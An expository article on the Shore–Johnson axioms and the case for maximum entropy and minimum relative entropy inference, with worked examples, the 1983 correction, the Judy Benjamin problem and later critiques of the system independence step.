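# The Shore–Johnson axioms as a justification of maximum entropy and minimum relative entropy

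## The two principles and the question of why entropy should decide

The Shore–Johnson axioms are four requirements on methods for revising a probability distribution when new information arrives in the form of averages. John Shore and Rodney Johnson, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, set them out in a 1978 laboratory report, *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, and again in a 1980 journal article. They concluded that only one method meets all four, which is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy or, if there is a prior distribution, the one with the least entropy relative to that prior. Both rules were already known, and researchers had applied entropy maximisation to statistical mechanics, traffic networks, queues, the stock market and other subjects, but why anyone should follow these rules was still an open question.

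Both rules address the problem of choosing one probability distribution when the available information allows many. A system can be in any of n states, and someone who does not know their probabilities learns the average value of a quantity that depends on the state. That average gives one equation, and the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 gives another. With three or more states, infinitely many distributions usually satisfy both equations. Shore and Johnson call the new information a constraint, and it may also be a bound, such as an average of at least 5.

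### Jaynes's rule and Kullback's rule

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed an answer in 1957. Of all the distributions q that satisfy the constraints, choose the one with the largest entropy:

entropy of q = −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

This entropy comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, where it measures uncertainty about the next symbol in a message. It is zero when one state has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n states are equally probable. Physicists already had an entropy of the same form from Boltzmann and Gibbs. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an introduction to Jaynes's paper, recounts how he traced both to the same underlying logic. He recast statistical mechanics as a form of statistical inference.

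Jaynes's formula has no place for an earlier estimate of the probabilities. The statistician Solomon Kullback supplied one in 1959. Given a prior p and some constraints, choose the allowed distribution with the smallest relative entropy:

relative entropy of q to p = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Relative entropy is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so a person who learns nothing new keeps the prior. Kullback called the rule minimum directed divergence or minimum discrimination information. Shore and Johnson call it minimum cross-entropy, though "cross-entropy" now usually means a different quantity.

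Jaynes's rule is Kullback's rule with a uniform prior. If every pᵢ is 1/n, the relative entropy becomes log n minus the entropy of q. Since log n is fixed, minimizing the relative entropy is the same as maximizing the entropy.

The solutions therefore share a form. Take a single constraint Σ qᵢfᵢ = F, where fᵢ is the value of the quantity in state i. Attach a Lagrange multiplier to each of the two equations and look for a stationary point of

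Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − α(Σ qᵢ − 1) − λ(Σ qᵢfᵢ − F)

Setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero gives log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1 − α − λfᵢ = 0, and hence

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(λfᵢ) / Z, with Z = Σ pᵢ exp(λfᵢ)

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ takes the value that makes the average of f equal F. Relative entropy is strictly convex in q, so the stationary point is the unique minimum. The update multiplies each prior probability by a factor that depends only on fᵢ, so two states with the same value of f keep their prior ratio. Each further constraint adds a term to the exponent. A bound on the average acts like an equality constraint if the prior violates it. If the prior already satisfies every constraint, the update leaves it unchanged.

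Suppose the states are 0, 1 and 2, with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prior mean is 0.7, and one then learns that the mean is 1. Any distribution with that mean gives states 0 and 2 equal probability, so it has the form (s, 1 − 2s, s), with s between 0 and 1/2. Writing z for exp(λ), the minimum relative entropy solution is proportional to (0.5, 0.3z, 0.2z²). The first and last terms must be equal, so z² = 2.5 and z is about 1.581. Dividing each term by their total, about 1.474, gives the posterior (0.339, 0.322, 0.339). Jaynes's rule, which does not use the prior, gives each state probability 1/3.

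The two answers are this close more or less by accident. The exponential factor does not change the ratio q₁²/(q₀q₂), and once the mean is fixed, the answer depends on the prior only through that ratio. The ratio is 0.9 for this prior and 1 for a uniform one. Under the same constraint, a prior of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) would give about (0.450, 0.101, 0.450).

Larger problems need a computer. With six or more states and a constraint on the mean, finding z requires solving a polynomial of degree five or higher, which in general has no closed formula. Shore and Johnson had a program that handled 500 states and 10 constraints in about 15 seconds on a DEC-10.

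### Continuous quantities

The obvious extension of Jaynes's formula to a continuous quantity, which replaces the sum with the integral −∫ q log q dx, gives probabilities that depend on the variable used to describe the quantity. Suppose the side x of a square is known only to lie between 0 and 1. The integral is largest when q is uniform, so the probability that x is below 1/2 is 1/2. But the square can also be described by its area, y = x², which also lies between 0 and 1. Applied to y, the same rule makes y uniform. The side is below 1/2 exactly when the area is below 1/4, so the probability that the side is below 1/2 is now 1/4.

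Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, attributed the problem to the formula. Shannon's derivation covers only discrete distributions. Jaynes started from discrete points and, in the limit as they became denser, obtained −∫ q log(q/m) dx, where m is proportional to the limiting density of the points. A change of variable multiplies q and m by the same factor, so their ratio and the integral don't change. If m is uniform in x, then it is 1/(2√y) in terms of y, and the probability is 1/2 in either description.

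Apart from its sign, Jaynes's corrected formula is relative entropy with m as the prior. The ambiguity now lies in the choice of m, because the rule returns m when the only constraint is the range of x. Jaynes accepted this and took m to represent complete ignorance. He tried to derive it from the problem's symmetries, the changes of scale or location that leave a person's state of knowledge the same. Shore and Johnson treat m as an ordinary prior, an existing estimate from any source. On either view, a continuous problem needs a choice of m before maximizing entropy can select a distribution.

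### Where the averages come from

An expected value is a property of a probability distribution, and nobody observes one directly. Treating one as known is easiest to justify in physics. No one can follow the position or momentum of each molecule in a gas, but, as *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) points out, experimenters can measure or predict large-scale averages such as its energy or temperature. In most other work the information is a sample average. Jaynes's example in 1968 was an impurity atom in a crystal, for which a certain cosine had averaged 0.3 "in many previous instances". He set the expected value for the next atom to 0.3.

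Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, argued that this step is a separate rule that needs its own justification. He found Jaynes's argument for it unsatisfactory. Other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities. He also held that the choice among them is crucial to a long-running debate over whether entropy methods conflict with Bayesian conditioning on the data.

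In the three-state example, suppose that the mean of 1 was the average of ten draws. If the prior were correct, ten draws would average 1 or more about one time in six, so the sample is weak evidence that the expected value is exactly 1. A more cautious person might require only that the expected value lie within one standard error of the sample average, roughly between 0.75 and 1.25. Kullback's rule then moves the mean only to the lower bound, 0.75. The posterior is about (0.472, 0.307, 0.222), much nearer to the prior than (0.339, 0.322, 0.339), the posterior with the mean fixed at 1. Shore and Johnson's theory begins after this choice, with the expected values, or the bounds on them, taken as given.

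### The older justifications

Jaynes's first argument rested on a theorem of Shannon's. Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to vary continuously with the probabilities, to grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and, when a choice is split into successive choices, to equal the sum of their uncertainties, each weighted by the probability of reaching that choice. Entropy is the only function that meets these conditions, up to the base of the logarithm. Jaynes inferred that the distribution with the greatest entropy is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", and that using any other assumes information one does not have.

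Shore and Johnson did not dispute the theorem, but objected that it concerns what a measure of information should be like rather than how to take new information into account. A person can accept entropy as the measure of uncertainty and still choose a distribution in some other way. In the three-state case, leaving the prior aside, someone might average all the candidates (s, 1 − 2s, s) with equal weight on each s and settle on (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). They can admit that its entropy is 1.040 in natural logarithms, lower than the 1.099 for equal thirds. Showing that they made a mistake requires the further premise that the best distribution is the most uncertain one, which Shannon's requirements do not include. Accusing them of assuming information they lack doesn't help much, because that accusation depends on using entropy to measure the information.

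Relative entropy had a similar defence. It is the only measure of the information needed to move from the prior to the posterior that satisfies a given list of requirements. As with entropy, requirements on the measure don't explain why we should choose the posterior that minimizes it.

Jaynes also had an argument from counting, which does not depend on what uncertainty means. If an experiment is repeated M times, the number of possible sequences of results in which the states occur with frequencies f₁, …, fₙ is M!/((Mf₁)!⋯(Mfₙ)!). For large M, the logarithm of this number divided by M approaches the entropy of the frequencies. So among the frequencies that satisfy the constraint, those with the greatest entropy can arise in the most ways, by a factor that grows exponentially with M. In 1,000 trials with a mean of 1, frequencies of about a third each can arise in more than 10²⁵ times as many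 ways as (1/4, 1/2, 1/4).

This is probably the most persuasive of the older arguments, but it has limits, some of which Jaynes stated himself. Counting sequences predicts frequencies only if all sequences are equally likely to begin with, which already assumes a uniform prior. Jaynes denied that the argument proves the maximum entropy distribution will appear in a real experiment. Someone who knows two averages and someone who also knows a third will compute different distributions, and the results cannot match both. He claimed only that if the calculation includes every constraint at work in the experiment, the predicted frequencies are overwhelmingly the most likely. He also thought failed predictions were useful because they can reveal a missing constraint. Gibbs's calculations gave wrong heat capacities because they left out the discreteness of energy levels, which nobody yet knew about.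 But Jaynes meant the principle mainly for problems with no repeated experiment, where the counting argument is at best an analogy.

Jaynes also supported the rule by showing that it reproduces familiar results. For example, if one knows only the expected number of successes in n trials, maximising entropy over all 2ⁿ sequences of success and failure gives the binomial distribution. He thought no rival to entropy could match it in all these respects, and that someone could probably now prove it.

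After Shore and Johnson's work, Doyle (1982) offered another defence in *Why maximize entropy?*, based on a guessing game. A player announces a distribution q, an opponent picks the true distribution from those that satisfy the constraints, and the player receives log(qᵢ/pᵢ) when state i occurs. Kullback's rule gives the player the best guaranteed average payoff. In the three-state example with prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), it pays −0.388, 0.070 or 0.528 depending on the state, which averages 0.070 under every distribution with mean 1. A player who announced equal thirds could average as little as 0.053, if the opponent put half the probability on each outer state.

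Doyle asked whether he had rigged the game to give the answer he wanted. His best defence, which he owed to Roger Rosenkrantz, was that the logarithm is roughly the only payoff under which a player who knows the true distribution always does best to announce it. That holds only for payoffs that depend on nothing but the probability announced for the state that occurred. A quadratic payoff, which also depends on the other probabilities, rewards honesty too, but the cautious strategy under it is to maximise a function other than entropy, so Doyle's result depends largely on his choice of a logarithmic payoff.

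### Requirements on the method of inference

These arguments leave unanswered a question that Shore and Johnson put this way: "Why maximize entropy; why not some other function?" They approached this question by placing requirements on the method of inference rather than on a measure of information. They treat revision as an operation that takes a prior and a constraint and returns a posterior, and they require that whenever there are two ways to use the same information, both lead to the same result. They followed the example of the physicist Richard Cox, who had derived the ordinary rules of probability from a similar consistency requirement.

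The square shows the kind of failure Shore and Johnson had in mind. A method that gives 1/2 when one works with the side and 1/4 when one works with the area is inconsistent, whatever one thinks about uncertainty. Their four axioms require the result to be unique and the same in any coordinates. It must also be the same whether independent systems are treated separately or jointly, and likewise for separate groups of states. Entropy does not appear in any of the axioms. Shore and Johnson do assume that the method minimises some well-behaved function of the posterior and the prior, but they do not specify which one.

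Shore and Johnson derive from their axioms that minimising any function other than relative entropy leads to inconsistency, unless that function always has its minimum at the same distribution, as any increasing function of relative entropy does. Jaynes's maximum entropy rule is the special case with a uniform prior. The result, if it holds, is the kind of proof Jaynes had expected in 1968, though Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, disputes that consistency alone can establish it.

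## The four axioms and the proof that they lead to relative entropy

Shore and Johnson write p∘I for the posterior that a method gives when it revises a prior p using new information I. Their axioms are conditions on the operator ∘. The theorem also depends on assumptions about what kind of operator ∘ is and what it acts on.

### The assumptions

The most important assumption is that the method minimises some well-behaved function H(q, p). Shore and Johnson call two such functions equivalent if they always reach their minimum at the same distribution.

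H can depend on the posterior and the prior but not on the constraint, which already excludes some methods. One example is averaging all the candidates, which gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) when the mean is known to be 1. Before the mean is known, the same method averages every distribution on three states and gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which also has mean 1. If this distribution has the smallest H of all distributions, it also has the smallest H among those with mean 1, so learning the mean should not change the answer. It does change, so averaging does not minimise any H. The theorem covers only methods that minimise some H, so it does not show that averaging breaks an axiom.

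The remaining assumptions are that there is an unknown true distribution and that the new information places it in a closed convex set. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Constraints that fix or bound expected values always give convex sets. If we learn only that one of two states has probability 0.9, without learning which, the set of possible distributions is not convex.

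The prior must also be positive everywhere, because a zero would mark a state as impossible, and Shore and Johnson include only states that have not yet been ruled out. A posterior may contain zeros, but one must remove the states with zero probability before using that posterior as the next prior.

### The axioms

**Uniqueness.** For any p and I, p∘I is a single distribution, because anyone who solves the same problem twice should get the same answer. Some natural measures of distance fail this requirement. Suppose states 0, 1 and 2 have prior probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and one learns that state 2 has probability 0.5. Minimising the total absolute change, Σ|qᵢ − pᵢ|, means taking a total of 0.3 from states 0 and 1, but every way of dividing it between them gives the same total change. The posteriors (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) therefore tie.

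**Invariance.** Let Γ stand for a change of coordinates, such as describing a square by its area instead of its side. Then

(Γp)∘(ΓI) = Γ(p∘I)

One can change coordinates and then update, or update and then change coordinates. With discrete states, the only changes of coordinates are relabellings.

**System independence.** Two systems have priors p₁ and p₂, and one receives information I₁ about the first and I₂ about the second. Then

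(p₁p₂)∘(I₁∧I₂) = (p₁∘I₁)(p₂∘I₂)

The left side updates the joint distribution using both pieces of information, and the right side updates each system's distribution separately and multiplies the results. Shore and Johnson require the two sides to be equal because the choice of method shouldn't matter when the information about each system is independent.

**Subset independence.** Divide the states into separate groups S₁, …, Sₙ, and write q\*Sₖ for the conditional distribution within group k. One learns the total probability of each group, M, and perhaps something about the distribution inside each group, Iₖ. With I for all the Iₖ together,

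(p∘(I∧M))\*Sₖ = (p\*Sₖ)∘Iₖ

So one can work out the probabilities inside a group either from the whole problem or from that group alone.

For example, if we learn that state 2 has probability 0.5, states 0 and 1 must share the other 0.5, but we have learned nothing about how to divide it. Their prior probabilities within this group, 0.625 and 0.375, should therefore stay the same. Minimising relative entropy gives (0.3125, 0.1875, 0.5), which keeps their ratio at 5 to 3. Minimising the squared distance Σ(qᵢ − pᵢ)² subtracts 0.15 from each of the two states and gives (0.35, 0.15, 0.5), which changes the ratio to 7 to 3 without any information to justify the change.

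Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, nevertheless doubted that this axiom is obviously true. He borrowed a counterexample from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which someone learns that the physical probability of heads on the next flip of a coin is 2/3. This gives them reason to doubt that the coin came from the US mint, even supposing it lands heads. The news seems to concern only the total probability of heads, yet it changes a probability within the group of states where the coin lands heads.

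I₁ to Iₙ and M don't fully describe this news, though. It is also evidence about the coin's bias, and if the states include the possible biases, it rules out all but one of them. So the example probably doesn't violate the axiom, and Hunter himself thought supporters had a plausible response. His more general complaint is harder to answer. Someone who accepts subset independence because they already trust relative entropy, which satisfies it, can't then use the axiom to argue for relative entropy.

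### From the axioms to a logarithm

The proof narrows down H in stages. Subset independence and relabelling together reduce it to a sum over states:

H is equivalent to Σ f(qᵢ, pᵢ)

To see why, take three states in a group with a known total, and a constraint on the average of a quantity with values a₁, a₂ and a₃ in those states. Write Hᵢ for the derivative of H with respect to qᵢ. At the minimum, each Hᵢ equals α + λaᵢ for some multipliers α and λ, so

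(H₁ − H₂)/(H₂ − H₃) = (a₁ − a₂)/(a₂ − a₃)

By subset independence, the solution within the group doesn't depend on anything outside it, so the ratio on the left can depend only on the probabilities of these three states. Comparing overlapping groups shows that each Hᵢ depends only on qᵢ and pᵢ, apart from a factor and an added term that are the same for every state and don't move the minimum. Because relabelling the states doesn't change the solution, f is the same function for every state.

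For a continuous quantity the sum becomes ∫ f(q, p) dx, and invariance now has much more force. A change of coordinates multiplies q and p by the same factor at each point, and that factor can vary from point to point in almost any way. One can always choose coordinates in which the prior is uniform, and in those coordinates the posterior density is q/p. Since the answer has to be the same in every coordinate system, f can depend on the two densities only through this ratio, apart from an overall factor of q:

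H is equivalent to ∫ q h(q/p) dx

This excludes the integral of (q − p)², but it allows the integral of (q − p)²/p and infinitely many others. The system independence axiom is needed to select among them.

Write t for q/p and g(t) for the derivative of t·h(t). Suppose one learns the average of a₁(x₁) for the first system and of a₂(x₂) for the second. The condition for a minimum of the joint problem is

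g(t(x₁, x₂)) = α + μ₁a₁(x₁) + μ₂a₂(x₂)

Next comes the line on which the uniqueness claim turns. By the formula for system independence, the joint posterior is the product of the separate posteriors, so

**t(x₁, x₂) = t₁(x₁) t₂(x₂)**

Uffink and later critics object to this substitution. The review *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) treats the product condition as stronger than the axiom as Shore and Johnson state it in words.

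With the substitution, the rest follows quickly. Since q₁ and p₁ both integrate to 1, t₁ must equal 1 somewhere if it is continuous, and so must t₂. Evaluating the minimum condition at those points and combining the results gives

g(t₁t₂) = g(t₁) + g(t₂) − g(1)

The only smooth functions that turn products into sums in this way are logarithms plus a constant, so g(t) = A log t + B. Integrating g to recover t·h(t) gives

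H is equivalent to A ∫ q log(q/p) dx + constants

A must be positive for the solution to be a minimum. Relative entropy is the only candidate left.

It remains to show that relative entropy itself satisfies the axioms, since otherwise no method would. Strict convexity gives uniqueness, and invariance holds because q/p and q dx are the same in all coordinates. For subset independence, one can split relative entropy into a part that depends only on the group totals and a part for each group. M settles the totals, so one can minimise each group's part separately. For system independence, let w be any joint distribution, with marginals u and v, and write D(q‖p) for the relative entropy of q to p. Then

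D(w‖p₁p₂) = D(u‖p₁) + D(v‖p₂) + D(w‖uv)

The last term is zero when w is the product uv and positive otherwise. The constraints concern only u and v, so the minimum is always a product.

### Why additivity is not enough

System independence is a stronger requirement than additivity. H is additive if its value for two independent systems is the sum of its values for each. This constrains H only at product distributions, so when one minimises H over all joint distributions, one that is not a product may have a lower value.

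The reversed relative entropy, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), is additive and satisfies uniqueness, invariance and subset independence, but it violates system independence. Suppose the prior for two coins gives each of the four joint outcomes probability 1/4, and we learn that each coin has probability 3/4 of landing heads. Updating the coins separately and multiplying gives two heads a probability of 0.5625. The reversed relative entropy of this product is 0.288, twice its value for one coin, as additivity requires. But the joint distribution that gives two heads 0.592, two tails 0.092 and each mixed outcome 0.158 has the same marginals and a lower value, 0.264. Minimising the function over all joint distributions with these marginals therefore makes the coins correlated, although the information concerned each coin separately.

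### The 1983 correction

Shore and Johnson originally applied the result to discrete states as well. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, reported that this was an error, because the four axioms do not imply the principle of minimum relative entropy when restricted to discrete states.

The reason is that invariance is so much weaker for discrete states. Relabelling them never stretches q and p, so nothing forces f to depend on their ratio. Consider the rule that minimises

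Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ^β)

for some fixed number β. Its solutions are proportional to pᵢ^β exp(λfᵢ), where fᵢ is again the value in state i of the quantity whose average one has learned. They are unique, and relabelling doesn't affect them. A power of a product is the product of the powers, so the rule satisfies system independence. It also satisfies subset independence, because dividing the priors in a group by their total changes every pᵢ^β in that group by the same factor.

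So all four axioms hold for every β. Kullback's rule is the case β = 1. Setting β = 0 ignores the prior, and setting β = 2 counts it twice. With β = 2, someone who received no new information would still change a prior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.658, 0.237, 0.105).

Johnson and Shore fixed this by adding an axiom that the posterior equals the prior if the new information is consistent with the prior. Only β = 1 satisfies this axiom. They didn't need it for continuous quantities, because a change of coordinates affects q and p^β differently unless β is 1. Jaynes's rule doesn't need it either, because with a uniform prior every β gives the maximum entropy distribution.

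The extra axiom is hard to reject. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, justify a similar condition by saying that without new information there is no reason to change one's mind. *Constraints and relative entropies in nonextensive statistical mechanics* (2004) lists it as the fifth of Shore and Johnson's axioms. But it differs in kind from the other four, which compare two ways of solving a problem, because it says what the answer to a particular problem should be. So with discrete states, the case for minimum relative entropy needs a rule against changing one's mind for no reason, as well as consistency between methods.

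### The Judy Benjamin problem

One consequence of the theorem has troubled philosophers since *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (Van Fraassen, 1981). In the paper's example, Judy Benjamin, a soldier from the film *Private Benjamin*, is lost during a war game. She may be in Red Army territory or in that of her own Blue Army, each divided into a headquarters area and a second company area. She gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. An officer then tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its headquarters area. The problem is what probability she should now give to being in Red territory.

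Minimising relative entropy gives about 0.117 for the Red second company area, 0.351 for Red headquarters and 0.533 for Blue, so the probability of Red falls from 1/2 to about 0.467. Most people first answer that it stays at 1/2, because the message seems to concern only where in Red territory she would be.

To see where the change comes from, let m be the posterior probability of Red. The relative entropy is then

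m log(m/½) + (1 − m) log((1 − m)/½) + 0.131m

where 0.131 is the relative entropy of (1/4, 3/4) to (1/2, 1/2). The first two terms are smallest at m = 1/2. But changing the probabilities inside Red has a cost in proportion to m, so the total is smaller if Red becomes a little less probable.

Van Fraassen compared this to wishful thinking. If the officer had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue would have risen to about 0.58, so the more likely Red headquarters becomes within Red, the safer Benjamin feels. A report of 1/4 would also have reduced the probability of Red to 0.467, and only a report of exactly 1/2 would have left it unchanged. If she knows that a report is coming and that it won't be 1/2, she can predict before hearing the number that Red will become less probable, so she seems to have no reason not to lower its probability immediately.

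This doesn't contradict subset independence, which applies when one also learns the total for each group. If the officer had added that Red still had probability 1/2, Benjamin's posterior would have been 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. The four axioms don't require Red to stay at 1/2 when the officer gives no total.

Some philosophers want the probability of Red to stay at 1/2. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Judy can use Jeffrey's rule, which assigns new probabilities to the members of a partition and leaves the conditional probabilities within each member unchanged. According to McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, they also favour minimising the reversed relative entropy. This keeps Red at exactly 1/2, because the penalty for changes inside Red is weighted by Red's prior probability, which is fixed. But minimising the reversed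 relative entropy also made the two coins correlated, so keeping the intuitive answer this way satisfies three of the four axioms and violates system independence.

The philosopher P. M. Williams gave van Fraassen a reply to the wishful thinking objection, and van Fraassen added it in a footnote. As the officer's number approaches 1, the probability of Blue approaches 2/3. At the limit Benjamin learns that she is not in the Red second company area, and ordinary conditioning on that fact also gives Blue 2/3. If reports of this form never affected Blue, its probability would have to jump from 1/2 to 2/3 at the limit. Van Fraassen thought this might begin to supply the justification he had found missing. Williams's reply is a good argument that some effect on Blue is reasonable, at least for reports close to 1, but it doesn't explain why reports of 1/4 and 3/4 should have the same effect.

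Lukits (2014), in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports the entropy answer after all, and that opponents improperly use independence assumptions. The answer of 1/2 does require Benjamin to assume, without the officer having told her, that whether she is in Red territory is independent of what he reports about the areas inside it.

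Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the entropy answer by arguing that Benjamin is being charitable to the officer, assuming that his report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. McCutcheon responds by analyzing the example that led Vasudevan to this view and giving a new one that supports Douven and Romeijn's side. If Vasudevan is right, the answer of 0.467 depends on how the officer chose what to report. Shore and Johnson's operator can't take that into account, because its only inputs are the prior and the constraint.

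## Whether consistency requires independence by default

Shore and Johnson obtain a logarithm only because they assume that the joint posterior of two systems is the product of their separate posteriors. Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, argued that consistency alone allows a wider class of functions, the integrals of q(q/p)^s for various powers s, and that relative entropy is only one case. Uffink (1995) similarly held that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on "unreasonably strong assumptions", and that rules based on Rényi entropies satisfy the reasonable part of the requirements.

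In *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, Jizba and Korbel (2018) trace the disagreement to the product step. They object that having no information about a dependence is different from knowing there is none.

### Two components that may fail

Suppose a machine has two components, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and nobody knows whether the failures are linked. Let z be the probability that both fail. Each component then fails alone with probability 0.1 − z, and both work with probability 0.8 + z. The two failure rates allow any z from 0 to 0.1. If the failures are independent, z is 0.01. If a shared power supply causes every failure, z is 0.1.

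Start from a uniform prior over the four outcomes and apply different members of the Rényi family.

- For r = 1, maximising the entropy requires z(0.8 + z) = (0.1 − z)², which gives z = 0.01.
- For r = 2, the rule minimises the sum of squares, (0.8 + z)² + 2(0.1 − z)² + z². Its derivative, 1.2 + 8z, is positive throughout the range, so z = 0.
- For r = 1/2, the rule maximises √(0.8 + z) + 2√(0.1 − z) + √z, which gives z ≈ 0.026.

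| r | Probability that both fail | Probability that the second fails if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| limit as r → 0 | 0.034 | 0.34 |
| 1/2 | 0.026 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 4/3 or more | 0 | 0 |

The example partly supports the objection. The two failure rates don't imply that z is 0.01, and an engineer who relied on that figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. But the other answers assume at least as much about how the failures are linked. With r = 2, someone who sees one component fail becomes certain that the other is working, and with r = 1/2 they become more worried about it. The uniqueness axiom requires a single joint distribution, so every rule must give a specific value of z. Someone who wants to stay neutral about the link has to report the whole range from 0 to 0.1, which is not the kind of method Shore and Johnson studied.

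### What each reading allows

On the known independence reading, separate and joint treatment must agree when one knows that the systems are independent. The joint problem then considers only products uv, and for these

Σᵢⱼ (uᵢvⱼ)^r = (Σᵢ uᵢ^r)(Σⱼ vⱼ^r)

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − r) shows that the Rényi family's function for the pair is the product of its values for the two systems. Both factors are positive, and the constraints on u don't involve v, so the product is largest when each factor is largest. Treating the systems jointly therefore gives the same result as treating them separately, for every r. In the machine example, the only product distribution with the right failure rates has z = 0.01, and every member of the family selects it.

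This reading is odd in one respect, because the theorem doesn't cover known independence as a constraint. Shore and Johnson consider only convex sets of distributions, and the set of product distributions isn't convex. If two components are both certain to work, or both certain to fail, their joint distribution is a product, but an equal mixture of those two distributions makes the components perfectly correlated.

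The product rule reading is much stronger. It requires a product whenever the priors are independent and no constraint links the systems, even though the method searches over all joint distributions. Suppose one learns the average of a for the first system and of b for the second. With a uniform prior and r other than 1, the joint solution satisfies

w^(r−1) = α + λa + μb

wherever w is positive. If w were a product uv, the left side would be a function of a times a function of b. A sum of this form can equal such a product only if λa or μb is constant, so that one of the two averages has no effect. At r = 1 the left side becomes log w, which turns products into sums, and the difficulty disappears. Only r = 1 survives.

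Jizba and Korbel state the wider result as a theorem, which they credit to Uffink. A method satisfies the axioms if and only if it maximises (Σ qᵢ^r)^(1/(1−r)), or an increasing function of it, for some positive r. In their version, uniqueness, relabelling and subset independence give a sum over states, and system independence then restricts the terms of the sum to powers. A fifth axiom, maximality, makes the uniform distribution the solution when there is no prior information. It is the uniform-prior case of the axiom that Johnson and Shore added in 1983. To obtain Shannon's entropy alone, Jizba and Korbel need one more axiom, strong system independence, which allows one to treat disjoint subsystems as having independent distributions.

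They use maximality to restrict r to positive values, and say that this excludes the Burg entropy, Σ log qᵢ. That seems to be a mistake, because Σ log qᵢ is largest for a fixed total when all the probabilities are equal, so the Burg entropy satisfies maximality too. It is the limit r → 0 in the table, and with a uniform prior it gives the same answers as the reversed relative entropy that made the two coins correlated. Including it slightly enlarges the class of admissible rules but doesn't affect the main point.

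Many recent authors accept the diagnosis. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) describes the product step as a hidden and unjustified assumption. Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, adds that strong system independence often fails in real, strongly correlated systems. Somazzi's objection is different from Uffink's and weaker. The product rule specifies what someone should believe when they have no information about a link between systems. It doesn't require real systems to be independent, and anyone who knows that two systems are correlated can add the correlation as a constraint.

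### Agreement about each system alone

Korbel's wording of the axiom matches neither reading. It requires the marginals of the inferred joint distribution to equal the distributions inferred for each system separately. This does not fix the correlation between the systems, so it looks like the pure consistency condition that the critics want. A small example contradicts Korbel's claim that the condition admits the whole Rényi family.

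Take r = 1/2, a uniform prior, and two systems in which A can be 1, 2 or 3 and B can be 0 or 2. The joint solution has the form (α + λA + μB)^(−2). One such distribution is

w proportional to (A + B)^(−2)

and it is the solution when the constraints are its own averages of A and B. Adding over B gives a marginal for A of about (0.706, 0.198, 0.096), with a mean of 1.390. But if one considers A alone and requires the same mean, the solution for r = 1/2 is proportional to (A + 0.154)^(−2), or about (0.704, 0.202, 0.094). So including an unrelated system in the calculation has changed the answer about A.

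The difference at r = 1/2 is small, but the marginals differ for every r except 1 and 2, provided that a takes at least three values, both averages affect the answer and no probability is zero. In a separate problem, u^(r−1) is a linear function of a. In the joint problem, w^(r−1) is a linear function of a for each value of b, but adding the probabilities over b and then raising the total to the power r − 1 gives a function of a that isn't linear.

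For r = 2, the sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the marginals agree with the separate solutions until some joint probability reaches zero. Suppose A is 0, 1 or 2, B is 0 or 2, and w is proportional to 3 − A − B, with negative values replaced by zero. This w is the r = 2 solution for its own averages of A and B, and its marginal for A is (0.571, 0.286, 0.143). The separate solution for A with the same mean is (0.548, 0.333, 0.119), so r = 2 fails as well.

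Jizba and Korbel's general formula for the joint solution doesn't show this difficulty, because they derive it by substituting the equations for the separate problems into the joint one. This assumes each constraint keeps essentially the same multiplier in the joint problem. In the machine example with r = 1/2, their formula, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives each component a failure probability of about 0.092 instead of the required 0.1.

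Within the Rényi family, only r = 1 meets the requirement of agreement about each system alone. This isn't a full uniqueness proof, since functions outside the family might also meet it. A defender of r = 1/2 could also reject the requirement, arguing that if A and B are correlated, information about B may well bear on A. That would be a good reply if the correlation came from evidence, but here the rule itself introduced it.

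### One report or two

Dimitrov, in *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information*, locates the gap in Shore and Johnson's proof elsewhere, in their treatment of equivalent functions, but he also recovers the logarithm. He imagines two researchers who each measure the average of a different variable. Each updates on their own result, then on the other's. A third person updates on both results at once. Dimitrov requires all three to end with the same distribution.

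The machine example shows what this excludes. Suppose someone learns the first component's failure rate, updates, and then uses the result as the prior when the second rate arrives. For any r, the first update multiplies the uniform prior by a factor that depends only on the first component, and the second multiplies the result by a factor that depends only on the second component, so z is 0.01. If both rates arrive together, r = 1/2 gives 0.026 and r = 2 gives 0. Only r = 1 gives 0.01 in both cases. For any other r, the probability assigned to a joint failure depends on whether the two rates arrive together or separately.

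This is a better argument for the product than simply declaring that systems should stay independent, because it appeals only to different ways of using the same information. Dimitrov concedes that relative entropy also fails his test when the two averages concern the same variable, because the second update usually changes the first average and so loses the earlier information. Relative entropy passes if the first constraint is kept while the second is added, since minimising it then gives the same answer as if both averages had arrived at once. But r = 1/2 still fails when the first constraint is kept, because its two-stage answer of 0.01 already satisfies both failure rates and so doesn't change.

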